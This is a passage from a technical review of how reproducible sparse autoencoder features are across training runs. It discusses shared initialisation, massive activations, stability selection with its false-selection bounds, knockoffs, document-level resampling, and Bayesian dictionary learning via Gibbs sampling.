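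| Archetypal, shared centroids | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| TopK, starting from the shared centroids | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

An ordinary TopK SAE that starts from the centroids agrees across runs better than the archetypal SAE. For both, the runs start at a distance of zero from each other, so they drifted further apart with the constraint than without it. Brzozowski and Chung also report an archetypal SAE with the constraint switched off. Its numbers exactly match the last row, but switching off the constraint turns the archetypal SAE into that TopK SAE, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

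These small experiments cover one class of images and one layer of one language model, without a search for better settings, whereas Fel and colleagues trained on all of ImageNet. The constraint might help at that scale, but the original score can't show that it does, because the shared start alone is enough to produce close agreement.

### The uncentred-cosine problem

Cosine similarity measures angles from the origin, so vectors that share a large offset have a high cosine similarity even if they differ in every other respect. Suppose two vectors each consist of a common mean of length 2 plus an individual part of length 1, with the individual parts perpendicular to the mean and to each other. Their cosine similarity is 4/5 = 0.8, which would count as a match.

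Brzozowski and Chung found such an offset in both of their data sets. The average similarity between two centroids was 0.362 on Pythia and 0.298 on DINOv2. Subtracting the mean activation reduced these averages to 0.002 and −0.001.

The size of the distortion depends on how similar the features really are. If the common mean accounts for a share m of each vector's squared length, and the individual parts have a similarity of s, then

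measured similarity = m + (1 − m)s

With m = 0.362, features pass the 0.7 threshold when s is only 0.53. The offset changes high similarities much less. If the trained DINOv2 features kept the same offset as the centroids, a measured 0.927 would correspond to about 0.90. The offset can distort counts of matches around the threshold, but it explains little of the archetypal SAE's high score. The shared start is the more serious problem, and it remained after Brzozowski and Chung centred the activations.

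It's unclear whether the original scores contain this distortion. Fel and colleagues say they standardised each entry of the activations, which would have removed the mean. Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or the accompanying software library and conclude that the scores were computed without it, but the public code may differ from the code that produced the full results. Brzozowski and Chung also object to standardising each entry of a language model's activations separately, because the choice of axes is arbitrary and rescaling each axis changes the angles between features.

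### What the archetypal method may still offer

Some of the evidence for archetypal SAEs doesn't depend on agreement between runs. Fel and colleagues compared features with the directions that image classifiers use to recognise each class. They measured how similar each class's direction was to the closest feature, then averaged over classes. On the classifier ViT with 32,000 features, the average was 0.29 for a TopK SAE and 0.50 for the relaxed archetypal SAE with the largest offset they tried. But on ConvNeXt with only 512 features, the same archetypal setting scored below TopK.

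They also made collages of four objects and tested whether single features could detect each object. On DINOv2, accuracy rose from 0.81 with TopK to 0.95 with the archetypal SAE. The TopK score is weaker than it looks, because each data set had 9 to 20 kinds of object, so a detector that always reported an object as absent would be right 56% to 80% of the time.

These results suggest that archetypal features can be more useful, but they don't show that the convex-hull constraint is responsible. Neither benchmark included a TopK SAE that started from the same centroids.

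The evidence is less favourable on text. Gerasimov and colleagues left archetypal SAEs out of their comparison because they couldn't get competitive reconstruction from them, which fits the low 75.8% on Pythia. The method still helps interpretation, because a feature without an offset is an average of representative activations that a researcher can inspect. A shared start may also be practical, since two groups that begin with the same centroids will get similar dictionaries and can reuse each other's labels, much as they could if they shared a random seed.

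### Important features that fail to recur

The archetypal score was high for a reason unrelated to learning. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, describe features that seem crucial to a network but almost never reappear in another run. They trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models and measured each feature's importance by how much worse the model predicted the next token when that feature was set to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with the roughly 27 that would be expected for 50 features chosen at random.

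The cause is massive activations, extremely large values in a few entries of the activation vector on a few tokens, often the first token of a text. They are linked to attention sinks, tokens that receive much of the model's attention. Massive activations stretch the data along one direction, the first principal component (PC1), which accounts for 97% of the variance in GPT-2.

An SAE has to reconstruct PC1 to achieve a low error, but it can do so in many ways. Let v be the direction of PC1 and a the size of the signal along it. One feature pointing along v with activation a is enough. Two features tilted 60 degrees to either side also work:

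d₁ = 0.5v + 0.87u

d₂ = 0.5v − 0.87u

a d₁ + a d₂ = a v

Here u can be any unit vector perpendicular to v, because the sideways parts cancel. TopK doesn't penalise large activations, so both solutions are equally good as long as they use at most k active features. A second run may use another sideways direction, perpendicular to u. Its features have a similarity of only 0.25 to those of the first run, although both runs reconstruct PC1 perfectly.

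The same example shows why these features look so important. Setting d₁ to zero leaves a d₂, whose sideways part no longer cancels. The resulting error is as large as the error from losing the whole PC1 signal. If the tilt is more than 60 degrees, removing one feature causes a larger error than removing both.

Delisle and Tan call the partly aligned features tiles. Each model had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of the features in use. At most 2.6% of a model's tiles recurred in another run. Features that pointed almost exactly along PC1 recurred every time, but half of the dictionaries had no such features.

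Two experiments support this explanation. In the first, Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways part of each of the top 50 features, leaving the reconstruction of PC1 intact. In four of the most affected models, this still produced 88% to 100% of the damage. In the second, they added an L1 penalty to the TopK SAE. The two tilted features need a total activation of 2a where an aligned one needs a, so the penalty favours alignment. On GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 6% to 95%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%. This may also help explain why L1 SAEs have been more stable than TopK SAEs in most comparisons.

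### Removing the dominant direction

The proposed correction, called bypass, subtracts the PC1 component from each activation before it enters the SAE, then adds the component back to the SAE's output. The language model still receives the signal, but the SAE no longer has to reconstruct it from features. A simpler correction keeps the existing SAE and excludes features from the importance ranking if their squared cosine similarity to PC1 is at least 0.01, which removes between 0.7% and 3.9% of the features.

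The table gives the share of features with a match in another run:

| Model | Variance on PC1 | All features | Top 50 | Top 50 without PC1-aligned features | Top 50 with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 48% | 6% | 95% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 47% | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.9% | 66% | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 96.4% | 63% | 6% | 90% | 92% |
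| Gemma 2 2B | 78.1% | 58% | 87% | 96% | 93.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0% | 58% | 92% | 92% | 94.5% |

The problem never occurred in the two Gemma models, where PC1 is least dominant. In the other models, most of the top 50 features recur with either correction. The corrections don't solve instability in general, since with bypass 44% of all GPT-2 features recurred, a slightly lower share than before.

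PC1 is a real direction that GPT-2's predictions depend on, even though the tiles don't recur. When Delisle and Tan replaced the PC1 component of GPT-2's activations with its average, the prediction loss rose from 3.93 to 4.73. The direction is well defined, and only its division into features is arbitrary. The same is true of the shared subspaces of unstable features, but here the subspace has a single dimension.

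### Whether stable features carry most of the signal

Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features from a GPT-2 SAE did far more harm than removing four times as many unstable ones, but Delisle and Tan found that the most damaging features to remove are almost all unstable. These results appear to conflict, since both groups set features to zero in TopK SAEs on neighbouring layers of the same model.

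Much of the difference comes from which features they examined. The random draws of Gerasimov and colleagues describe typical features, whereas Delisle and Tan looked at the extreme top of a ranking, where about 65 tiles among roughly 2,900 features can take most of the places. Further down the ranking, their results agree with the earlier finding. From their figures for the top 50, 150 and 300 features in GPT-2, the share that recurs can be calculated for each band:

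| Rank by importance | Share with a match in another run |
|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | 5.5% |
| 51 to 150 | 66% |
| 151 to 300 | 74% |
| All features | 47% |

Across all features, importance and reproducibility had a weak positive correlation in every model, between 0.11 and 0.19.

Preprocessing probably matters too. Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 SAEs explained 99.6% of the total variance but only 86% of the variance outside PC1. Gerasimov and colleagues' main SAE had five times as many features but explained only 89% of the total. If PC1 had made up 97% of the variance in their data and the SAE had reconstructed it well, that figure would have been above 97%. PC1 therefore can't have been nearly as dominant, and their dictionaries may have contained few tiles. They normalised activations by the mean and standard deviation, which would have shrunk the few entries that hold massive activations if they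 normalised each entry separately.

The choice of tokens also has a large effect. When Delisle and Tan excluded the first token of each passage from the importance measurement, the share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 5.5% to 70%, even though the dictionaries were the same. Their passages had at most 128 tokens. In longer passages, first tokens make up a smaller part of the average loss, so the tiles would rank lower.

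The two findings are therefore compatible, although nobody has tested this directly. Ranking the features of the 96 GPT-2 SAEs by importance, with and without the first token, would show whether any tiles were present. Until then, the claim that stable features carry most of the signal is best limited to typical features in data without a dominant direction.

### Checks for a stability score

Runs need independent starts, which are easiest to verify by reporting the distance between the runs' initial dictionaries. For 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the average distance to the nearest neighbour in another random set is about 0.87. A much lower value means that part of the final agreement was present before training. Methods that start from centroids can compute them separately for each run.

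Centring the activations removes a common offset but leaves a dominant direction in place. In Delisle and Tan's centred data, PC1 still accounted for 97% of GPT-2's variance. Researchers should therefore report the share of variance on PC1 and score the features aligned with it separately. They should also measure reconstruction outside PC1, because Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1.

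A stability score also needs a null model that includes anything that might create agreement artificially. For archetypal SAEs with shared centroids, the untrained dictionaries already score 1, so no result could exceed the null. The untrained network that Gerasimov and colleagues used is a good control for other purposes, but it lacks massive activations. At layer 6 of Pythia 160M, PC1 accounts for 92% of the variance in the trained model and about 4% in untrained models. Random Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance as the real activations would preserve the offset and the dominant direction.

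A feature's importance must be tested separately, and removing features one at a time isn't enough. When Delisle and Tan replaced a feature's positive activations with other positive values of the same feature instead of zero, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 features recurred. In Pythia 1.4B, the same change raised the share to only 27.5%. Because the ranking depends so much on how activations are replaced, it needs support from another kind of evidence.

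Delisle and Tan therefore tried to switch the models' choice between "is" and "are". They picked five features from a top 50 and copied their activations from a sentence with a singular subject into one with a plural subject, or the reverse. With the original top 50, this never worked in GPT-2 or Pythia 1.4B. After they excluded the PC1-aligned features, it worked in 9% of cases in GPT-2 and 32% in Pythia 1.4B. The success rates were nearly the same with the matching features from an independently trained SAE.

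## Stability selection: subsampling the data and counting selections

The 96 GPT-2 SAEs were all trained on the same text, so a feature could reappear in all of them and still depend on a few unusual documents. Stability selection tests how much a result depends on the data. An analyst repeats a selection procedure on many random halves of the data and keeps the variables selected in most of them. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2009) introduced the method in *Stability Selection* and proved a bound on the expected number of false selections. Neither the cluster quality index nor the reappearance count has such a bound.

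### Counting selections on half-samples

The method starts from a fixed list of p candidate variables, some of which are related to an outcome. In one of Meinshausen and Bühlmann's examples, the candidates are 4,088 genes of a bacterium and the outcome is how much vitamin B2 it produces. With only 115 samples, many genes correlate with production by chance. The Lasso, a common tool for such data, is a linear regression with an L1 penalty that sets most coefficients to exactly zero. It selects the genes with nonzero coefficients. How many it selects depends on the strength of the penalty, which is hard to choose.

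Stability selection wraps around the Lasso or any other selection procedure:

1. Draw a random half of the observations, without replacement.
2. Run the procedure on that half and record which variables it selects.
3. Repeat this about 100 times.
4. For each variable k, calculate the selection proportion Π_k, the share of half-samples in which the procedure selected it.
5. Keep the variables whose proportion reaches a cutoff π, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

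If the analyst tries several penalties, Π_k is the highest proportion that the variable reaches at any of them.

To test the method, Meinshausen and Bühlmann shuffled the values of 4,082 of the 4,088 genes across the samples, so that those genes could have no real relation to the outcome. The Lasso, with its penalty chosen by cross-validation, still selected 14 of the shuffled genes. Only three of the six intact genes stood out in a plot of the Lasso coefficients, while at least four stood out in a plot of the selection proportions. All six stood out when Meinshausen and Bühlmann also varied the penalty on each gene at random.

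### The bound on false selections

Let q be the average number of variables that the procedure selects on a half-sample, and let V be the number of noise variables (those with no relation to the outcome) that pass the cutoff. Then

E[V] ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

For a dictionary of p = 16,384 features and q = 100 selections per half-sample, q²/p is 0.61, so the bound is about 0.76 false selections at π = 0.9 and 3.1 at π = 0.6.

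The proof considers a single noise feature k, whose chance of selection on one half-sample is at most q/p, or 0.61%. This bound assumes that the noise variables are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels would not change the probabilities of selection, so they all have the same chance. It also assumes that the procedure is no worse than random guessing at telling related variables from noise.

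If the observations are independent, running the procedure on two disjoint halves of the data gives independent results. The chance that it selects k in both halves is then at most (q/p)², or 0.0037%.

A feature with a high selection proportion Π_k must often be selected in both halves of a split. For example, 100 splits produce 200 halves. If Π_k is 0.9, the feature is missing from 20 halves. These come from at most 20 splits, so the feature is selected in both halves of at least 80 splits. In general, the proportion of splits in which it is selected in both halves is at least 2Π_k − 1.

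To pass the cutoff of 0.9, then, k must appear in both halves of at least 80% of the splits. The expected share is at most 0.0037%, so by Markov's inequality the probability that k passes is at most 0.0037%/0.8, or 0.0047%. Multiplying by 16,384 features gives an upper bound of 0.76 on the expected number of such features that pass.

The bound limits the expected number of false selections but doesn't give a probability for each selected feature. A feature with Π_k = 0.95 does not have a 95% chance of being related to the outcome. The usefulness of the bound depends on how many features pass. When half-samples yield 100 selections on average, at most 111 features can reach a selection proportion of 0.9. A bound of 0.76 expected false selections is small relative to the result if 60 features pass, but large if only two do.

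The bound grows with the square of q, so the analyst controls it mainly through q. With 16,384 candidates, the bound stays below 1 only if the procedure selects at most 114 features per half-sample at π = 0.9, or 57 at π = 0.6. At q = 1,000 and π = 0.9, the bound is 76.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested the bound on two real genetics data sets, using artificial outcomes so that they knew which variables mattered. Exchangeability probably doesn't hold in such data, but the number of false selections stayed close to the intended limit. They state this limit as 2.5, although their formula gives 4 for the settings they describe.

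### Complementary pairs

SAE features are not exchangeable. Some fire thousands of times as often as others, and a feature that does not fire in most half-samples has almost no chance of being selected. Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed the need for the assumptions about exchangeability and random guessing. They draw the half-samples in complementary pairs, each made up of a random half of the data and the remaining half. Fifty pairs require 100 fits, the same number as before.

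The change also makes the theory match practice. The original bound applies to the average over all possible half-samples, and 15 observations already give 6,435 of them. Shah and Samworth's bound holds for any number of pairs, even one.

In exchange, the new bound doesn't count noise variables. It uses each variable's selection probability p_k, the chance that the procedure would select it on a new data set of half the size. For any level θ, it limits how many variables with p_k ≤ θ pass the cutoff:

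E[number that pass] ≤ θ/(2π − 1) × E[number selected on one half-sample]

Both counts include only variables with p_k ≤ θ. In the dictionary example, setting θ to q/p again gives a bound of 0.76, which now means that, on average, fewer than one feature with a selection probability of 0.61% or less will pass. The bound is much weaker for features that the procedure would select up to half the time. At π = 0.9, the average number of these features that pass is at most 62.5% of the average number selected from a single half-sample.

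Shah and Samworth also prove tighter bounds under a mild condition. For each variable, they consider the share of pairs in which the procedure selects it in both halves, and assume that the distribution of this share has a single peak. Their simulations typically showed this shape. With 50 pairs, the limits for the dictionary example are:

| Cutoff π | No condition | Single peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3.05 | 1.61 |
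| 0.75 | 1.22 | 0.62 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 |

The binomial intervals for reappearance counts can't replace these bounds. All the half-samples come from one data set and most overlap, so their results aren't independent. A thousand half-samples would give a precise selection proportion for that data set, but that proportion could still be far from the selection probability on new data.

### How correlated variables split the votes

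An important variable can have a low selection proportion if other variables carry nearly the same information. The Lasso tends to select only one variable from such a group, and which one it selects varies between half-samples, so the selections are divided among the group.

Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved this for a simple case. An outcome depends on a strong hidden variable and a weaker observed one. The analyst sees the hidden variable only through two equally noisy copies. As the sample grows, the selection proportion tends to 1/2 for each copy and to 1 for the weaker variable. At a cutoff of 0.6, stability selection would keep only the weaker variable. In a simulation with ten copies, many of the weaker variables also ranked above the copies, although any one copy would have predicted the outcome better.

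Their remedy is to group the correlated variables and count the half-samples in which the procedure selects at least one member of the group. In the simple case, the pair of copies then gets a proportion close to 1. Shah and Samworth's bound applies to any fixed grouping, with groups in place of variables. An analyst who estimates the groups should do so on separate data, so that the grouping doesn't depend on the half-samples.

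Vote splitting is likely in large dictionaries, which often contain several features for one concept. Suppose four features all fire on gendered words and a classifier needs only one of them. Each might be selected in 25% of the subsamples, so none would pass the selection threshold, even though every subsample selects one of the four. Researchers should group features by the correlation between their activations, even if their decoder directions differ, because the classifier uses only the activations.

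### Selecting features from a frozen dictionary

Stability selection works best with an SAE that stays fixed. Suppose a researcher has 10,000 labelled film reviews and one trained SAE. For each review, the researcher records the average activation of each of the 16,384 features. The researcher then fits a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on each half-sample to predict the label from these averages, setting the penalty so that about 100 features enter the model. Column k refers to the same feature in every regression, so Shah and Samworth's bound applies. The SAE processes each review only once, so running 100 regressions takes little compute compared with training even one new dictionary.

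The guarantee concerns the relation between the features and the label. It doesn't show that a feature would appear in another SAE. A feature that only one of 96 SAEs learned could be selected in every half-sample if it fired on the word "awful". Even features from an SAE for an untrained network could pass, because the network's activations still depend on which words are in the text.

The closest published example, *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025), applies knockoffs instead of stability selection to a public SAE for layer 3 of Pythia 70M. Knockoffs are synthetic copies of the features that imitate the correlations among the originals. The analyst generates them without using the labels, so they add no information about the label.

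The study used 4,096 examples from a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. Of the SAE's 32,768 features, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation and made a knockoff of each. A logistic regression with an L1 penalty then used all 1,024 variables to predict the label. The score of feature j is

W_j = |β_j| − |β̃_j|

where β_j is the coefficient of the feature and β̃_j that of its knockoff. A noise feature is as likely to score below zero as above it, so the number of features scoring −t or lower is an estimate of how many noise features score t or higher. The procedure picks the smallest threshold t for which

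(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

This limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of selections that are false, to 10%. The threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed, so at most 11 can have scored −0.158 or lower.

Knockoffs usually allow more selections than stability selection because they limit the share of selections that are false rather than the number. A limit of 10 per cent on 129 selections allows about 13 false ones. With 512 candidates and π = 0.9, keeping stability selection's bound on false selections below 1 would limit the procedure to 20 features per half-sample, and at most 22 could pass the threshold π.

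The 10% guarantee requires knockoffs that match the joint distribution of the features. Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian model, but SAE activations are mostly zero and never negative. With the wrong distribution, noise features may score higher than their knockoffs more than half the time, and the true error rate could exceed 10%. Repeating the analysis with shuffled labels would test this, since every selection would then be false, but Enkhbayar reports no such test.

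The study's other results add little. The average score of the selected features was 5.4 times the average absolute score of the rejected ones, but selecting the highest-scoring features makes a large gap almost inevitable. The classifier's 77.4% accuracy was measured on the examples it had trained on. The study also used a single random seed, and a new draw of knockoffs would probably change the selection. Counting selections over many draws would show which of the 129 features depend on the draw.

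Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the features carry real signal and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that about a quarter of the most active features help predict sentiment. A feature that responds to computer code could be highly reproducible and important to the model, yet fail this test because it has nothing to do with film reviews.

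A feature's relation to a label also doesn't show what happens when a researcher changes the feature. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that observed activations and outputs generally can't determine the effect of such a change. Natural text moves the activations only in certain directions, and an intervention can push them in a direction the data don't cover.

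In one example, Gemma 2 9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Setting the feature most associated with the task to zero hardly changed this probability, but zeroing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example afterwards to show the contrast. Across four combinations of model and SAE, a linear probe, which regresses the output on a feature's activation, predicted the right sign for only 17% to 35% of the features whose removal had an effect. The model's own gradients predicted the right sign for 91% to 97%. The gap is partly because the probe uses only the last token, while removing a feature changes earlier tokens too.

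### Retraining the dictionary on each half-sample

To find out whether a feature depends on the training text, a researcher has to train a new SAE on each half-sample. The theorem then no longer applies, because there is no fixed list of candidates. In both versions of stability selection, the selection procedure takes data and returns a subset of the same list, {1, …, p}, but each newly trained SAE returns 16,384 new directions in an arbitrary order.

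The proof fails at the step that squares the probability of selection, because that step requires the same k to be a candidate in both halves. Using the dictionary positions as the list of candidates doesn't help, because every SAE fills all its positions. This makes q equal to p, and the bound at π = 0.9 is then 16,384/0.8 = 20,480 false selections, more than the number of features.

An anchor SAE trained on the full data can provide a list of features, and we can count how many of the half-sample SAEs contain a match for each one. But both halves of the data helped determine what feature k is, so whether the first half yields a match for it depends on both halves. The results from the two halves are therefore no longer independent, even if the two SAEs have independent initial weights. The problem resembles testing a hypothesis on the data that suggested it.

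Training the anchor on separate documents fixes this. Its features then form a list that doesn't depend on the half-samples, and "selected" can mean that a half-sample SAE contains a match for the feature. If all the SAEs start from independent weights, Shah and Samworth's bound applies again, but p_k is now the probability that feature k reappears when both the initial weights and the text are new. With π = 0.9 and θ = 0.05, on average at most 51 of the 16,384 features could pass despite having a reappearance probability of 5% or less. For θ = 0.5 the limit is 5,120, which is too high to be useful.

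When text is plentiful, researchers can do better by giving every SAE its own documents. Subsampling makes sense when there are only 115 bacterial cultures, but public web corpora contain far more text than a hundred SAEs need. Runs on separate documents are independent, so the binomial intervals for reappearance counts apply directly. Compute is the limiting factor, because 50 complementary pairs process as many tokens as 50 full training runs, and 100 SAEs with separate full-sized samples would process twice as many.

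### How reproducibility changes with the amount of data

A half-sample SAE also differs from the full one because it is trained on less data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by training SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and comparing each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They counted a feature as shared only if both its encoder and decoder directions matched, following Paulo and Belrose's strict definition. One of the architectures they tested was BatchTopK, a form of TopK that limits the number of active features across a whole batch of tokens instead of for each token.

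| Model | SAE | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| Qwen3 8B | ReLU | 19% | 25% | 30% |
| Qwen3 8B | BatchTopK | 1% | 9% | 18% |
| Pythia 160M | ReLU | 24% | 29% | 32% |
| Pythia 160M | BatchTopK | 2% | 8% | 15% |

The share of common features rose with more data in every case, but reconstruction was already good with little data. One measure of reconstruction is how much of the model's ability to predict the next token remains when the SAE's output replaces the activations. For one BatchTopK SAE on Qwen3 8B, this measure was 98.4% with 5 million tokens and 98.9% with 500 million. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that a dictionary has enough data for its features to be reproducible.

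Ghosh and colleagues also prove that an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data will eventually learn the same features as one trained on all of it. The proof assumes that both runs have the same objective, that the training loss converges to its expected value on unlimited data, that the optimiser approaches the best solution, and that this solution is unique apart from the order of the features. Real SAEs may well violate the last two conditions.

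It is hard to attribute the rise to the data alone, partly because the tables of matches include no pair of 500-million-token SAEs with different seeds. If such a pair shared only 35% of its features, 29% would be close to the best possible result, but if it shared 80%, 29% would be poor.

Runs with less data may also have trained for fewer steps. Ghosh and colleagues say they fixed the number of training steps, but also that they used each activation only once. With their batches of 2,048 activations, 5 million tokens are enough for about 2,400 steps, less than half of the 5,000 steps over which they phase in the sparsity penalty. If the 5-million-token runs were that short, their features may match poorly because training stopped too early.

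Finally, both dictionaries may have started from the same initial weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show as examples, the feature has the same position in both dictionaries, which would be extremely unlikely with independent starts and thousands of positions. As with the archetypal SAEs, a shared start can create agreement that has nothing to do with the data. It could also raise the figures for ReLU SAEs in particular, because a feature that hardly trains would stay near the same starting direction in both dictionaries and so still match.

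### Why to resample documents instead of tokens

Ghosh and colleagues reduced the data by keeping a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the activations from each portion of a continuous stream of text. Even the 1% sample therefore spans the full stream of 500 million tokens. This is a reasonable way to study the effect of the number of activations, but it can't show how the results would change with different documents.

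Stability selection requires independent observations, and tokens from the same document aren't independent. They share a topic, an author and often rare names. Suppose a name occurs 40 times in one document and nowhere else, and 15 occurrences are enough for an SAE to learn a feature for it. If a researcher splits the data by token and trains an SAE on each half, each half gets about 20 occurrences, and both SAEs will learn the feature in most splits. If the researcher splits by document, one half gets all 40 occurrences and the other gets none. Only one SAE in each pair then learns the feature, so it appears in exactly half of the SAEs.

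| | Split by token | Split by document |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrences in the two halves | About 20 and 20 | 40 and 0 |
| Share of SAEs with the feature | About 96% | 50% |
| Share of pairs in which both have it | About 92% | 0% |

The feature would pass a cutoff of 0.9 in the token split, even though it depends entirely on one document.

Correlation between tokens of the same document can also have a large effect on ordinary averages. If each document has m tokens and a quantity has a correlation of ρ between tokens of the same document, the variance of its average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as for independent tokens. With 1,000 tokens per document and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is about 11, so a million tokens give as much information about the average as about 91,000 independent ones.

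The document is the smallest unit researchers should use to split the data, and sometimes a larger one is better. Web corpora contain copied pages and sites that repeat the same text on every page. If copies fall into both halves, they cause the same problem as splitting by token, so researchers should remove them or keep each group of copies in the same half.

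## Bayesian dictionary learning: a posterior over feature directions

Retraining an SAE on many sets of documents shows how much its features depend on the text, but every repetition takes a full training run. Bayesian dictionary learning is meant to provide this information from a single data set. It computes a posterior over the dictionary D, which gives each feature a range of plausible directions instead of one.

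### Sparse coding as a most-probable-value estimate

Ordinary sparse coding already has a probabilistic interpretation. Fang, Mudigonda and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Inference in Sparse Coding Models with Langevin Dynamics*, start from the model x = Dz + noise. The noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in each coordinate, and the prior on the codes z peaks at zero. For a fixed D, the posterior probability of a code is then proportional to exp(−E), where

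E = ‖x − Dz‖² / (2σ²) + λ Σ |z_k|

if the prior corresponds to an L1 penalty. Minimising E therefore gives the most probable code, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. An SAE with an L1 penalty minimises an expression of the same form, except that its codes have to come from the encoder.

The most probable value can be a poor summary of the posterior. Suppose there is a single feature whose activation z can't be negative, with σ = 1 and λ = 1, and the data point has a length of 1 along the feature. Then E = (1 − z)²/2 + z = 1/2 + z²/2, which is smallest at z = 0, so the MAP estimate is that the feature is off. But the posterior is half of a bell curve, with a mean of 0.80 and a 62% chance that z exceeds 0.5.

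MAP codes are too small on average, so the learning algorithm compensates by making the features longer. Fang and colleagues point out that the features would grow without limit if the algorithm did not rescale them after every step. MAP estimation fails under a prior that gives exact zeros a positive probability, because the most probable code is then all zeros whatever the data.

Standard algorithms also return only the best-fitting D. They don't report how quickly the fit worsens as a feature is rotated away from its estimated direction, which determines how precisely the data constrain that direction.

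### A full model of the dictionary

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2009), in *Non-Parametric Bayesian Dictionary Learning for Sparse Image Representations*, put a prior on every unknown quantity, partly because they wanted a measure of confidence in D and the codes. Their model, later known as beta process factor analysis (BPFA), splits each code into a switch and a weight. For activation vector i and feature k:

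x_i = D z_i + ε_i, with z_ik = s_ik · w_ik

d_k ~ N(0, I/d)

s_ik ~ Bernoulli(π_k)

π_k ~ Beta(a/K, b(K − 1)/K)

w_ik ~ N(0, σ_w²)

ε_i ~ N(0, σ² I)

The sign ~ means "has the distribution". Each feature d_k has a Gaussian prior that makes all directions equally likely and its length about 1 (d is the number of coordinates). The switch s_ik is 1 if feature k is active and 0 otherwise, and π_k is the probability that it is active. The beta distribution covers values between 0 and 1, and its parameters a and b control how many features tend to be active at once. As K grows, the distribution of that number approaches a Poisson distribution with mean a/b. The two variances, σ² and σ_w², have vague priors.

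The model in *Nonparametric Bayesian Dictionary Learning for Analysis of Noisy and Incomplete Images* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2010) is close to ordinary sparse coding. The negative logarithm of its posterior contains the usual squared reconstruction error and penalties on the lengths of the features and weights. The prior on the switches replaces the L1 penalty.

Yang, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Bayesian Dictionary Learning with a Gaussian Hierarchical Model*, give each code a Gaussian prior with its own unknown variance instead of using switches. If the data don't support a code, its variance shrinks and pushes the code towards zero, though not exactly to zero.

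### One cycle of Gibbs sampling

No formula gives the posterior of either model directly. Gibbs sampling approximates it by drawing each unknown in turn from its distribution given the current values of all the others. In BPFA, one cycle has five steps:

1. **Switches.** For each activation vector and feature, subtract the contributions of all the other features to get a residual r. The odds that the feature is on are π_k/(1 − π_k) times exp[(2w d_k·r − w²‖d_k‖²)/(2σ²)]. With π_k = 0.01, w = 1, σ = 0.25, a feature of length 1 and d_k·r = 0.9, the exponential is about 600. The odds are then about 6 to 1, so the sampler turns the feature on with a probability of 86%.
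2. **Weights.** If the switch is on, draw the weight from a Gaussian centred near the value that best fits the residual. If it is off, draw the weight from its prior.
3. **Features.** Draw d_k from a Gaussian with variance V in every coordinate and mean V Σ z_ik r_ik/σ², where V = 1/(Σ z_ik²/σ² + d) and both sums run over the activation vectors. The mean is a weighted average of the residuals in which the feature is active, shrunk slightly towards zero.
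4. **Frequencies.** Draw π_k from Beta(a/K + n_k, b(K − 1)/K + N − n_k), where n_k is the number of the N activation vectors on which feature k is currently active.
5. **Variances.** Draw σ² and σ_w² from their distributions given the current residuals and weights.

The sampler repeats the cycle many times. The analyst discards the early cycles, called the burn-in, and treats the later dictionaries as samples from the posterior. The variance V in step 3 falls as the feature's squared activations add up, which is how data make a feature more certain.

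### How the sampler infers the number of features

The researcher sets K to a generous upper limit. If a feature explains little, its switches turn off and its frequency π_k falls. The lower frequency makes the switches less likely to turn on again. Once all of them are off, the data no longer influence the feature's direction, and step 3 draws it from the prior.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on a 256 × 256 pixel photograph, with K = 256. They cut the photograph into 62,001 overlapping patches of 8 × 8 pixels and added noise. The sampler used about 196 features at a noise level of 15, 128 at 25 and 34 at 50. Because the photograph was the same each time, these numbers show how many features the data could support at each noise level, not how many the photograph contains.

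The unused features were active less than 0.1% of the time. A similar cutoff would be too strict for language models, where some features fire only once or twice per million tokens.

The inferred number of features also depends on which other quantities the model learns. Fang and colleagues made artificial images from a known set of bars and learned a dictionary with twice as many features as there were bars. When they fixed the probability that a feature is active, the surplus features shrank to almost nothing and one copy of each bar remained. When the model also learned this probability, it kept two copies of each bar, each active half as often.

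The frequencies π_k also have posteriors, but these can look more precise than they are. Zhou and colleagues set a = K and b = N/8. If a feature is active in 6,200 of the 62,001 patches, or 10%, step 4 gives a mean of 8.9% and a 95% interval from 8.7% to 9.1%. The interval excludes the observed share because the prior acts like about 7,700 extra patches without the feature. It is also too narrow, because the patches overlap and so aren't independent. Both problems would matter to a researcher reporting how often a feature fires, though they matter little for cleaning up a photograph.

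### What the published tests measured

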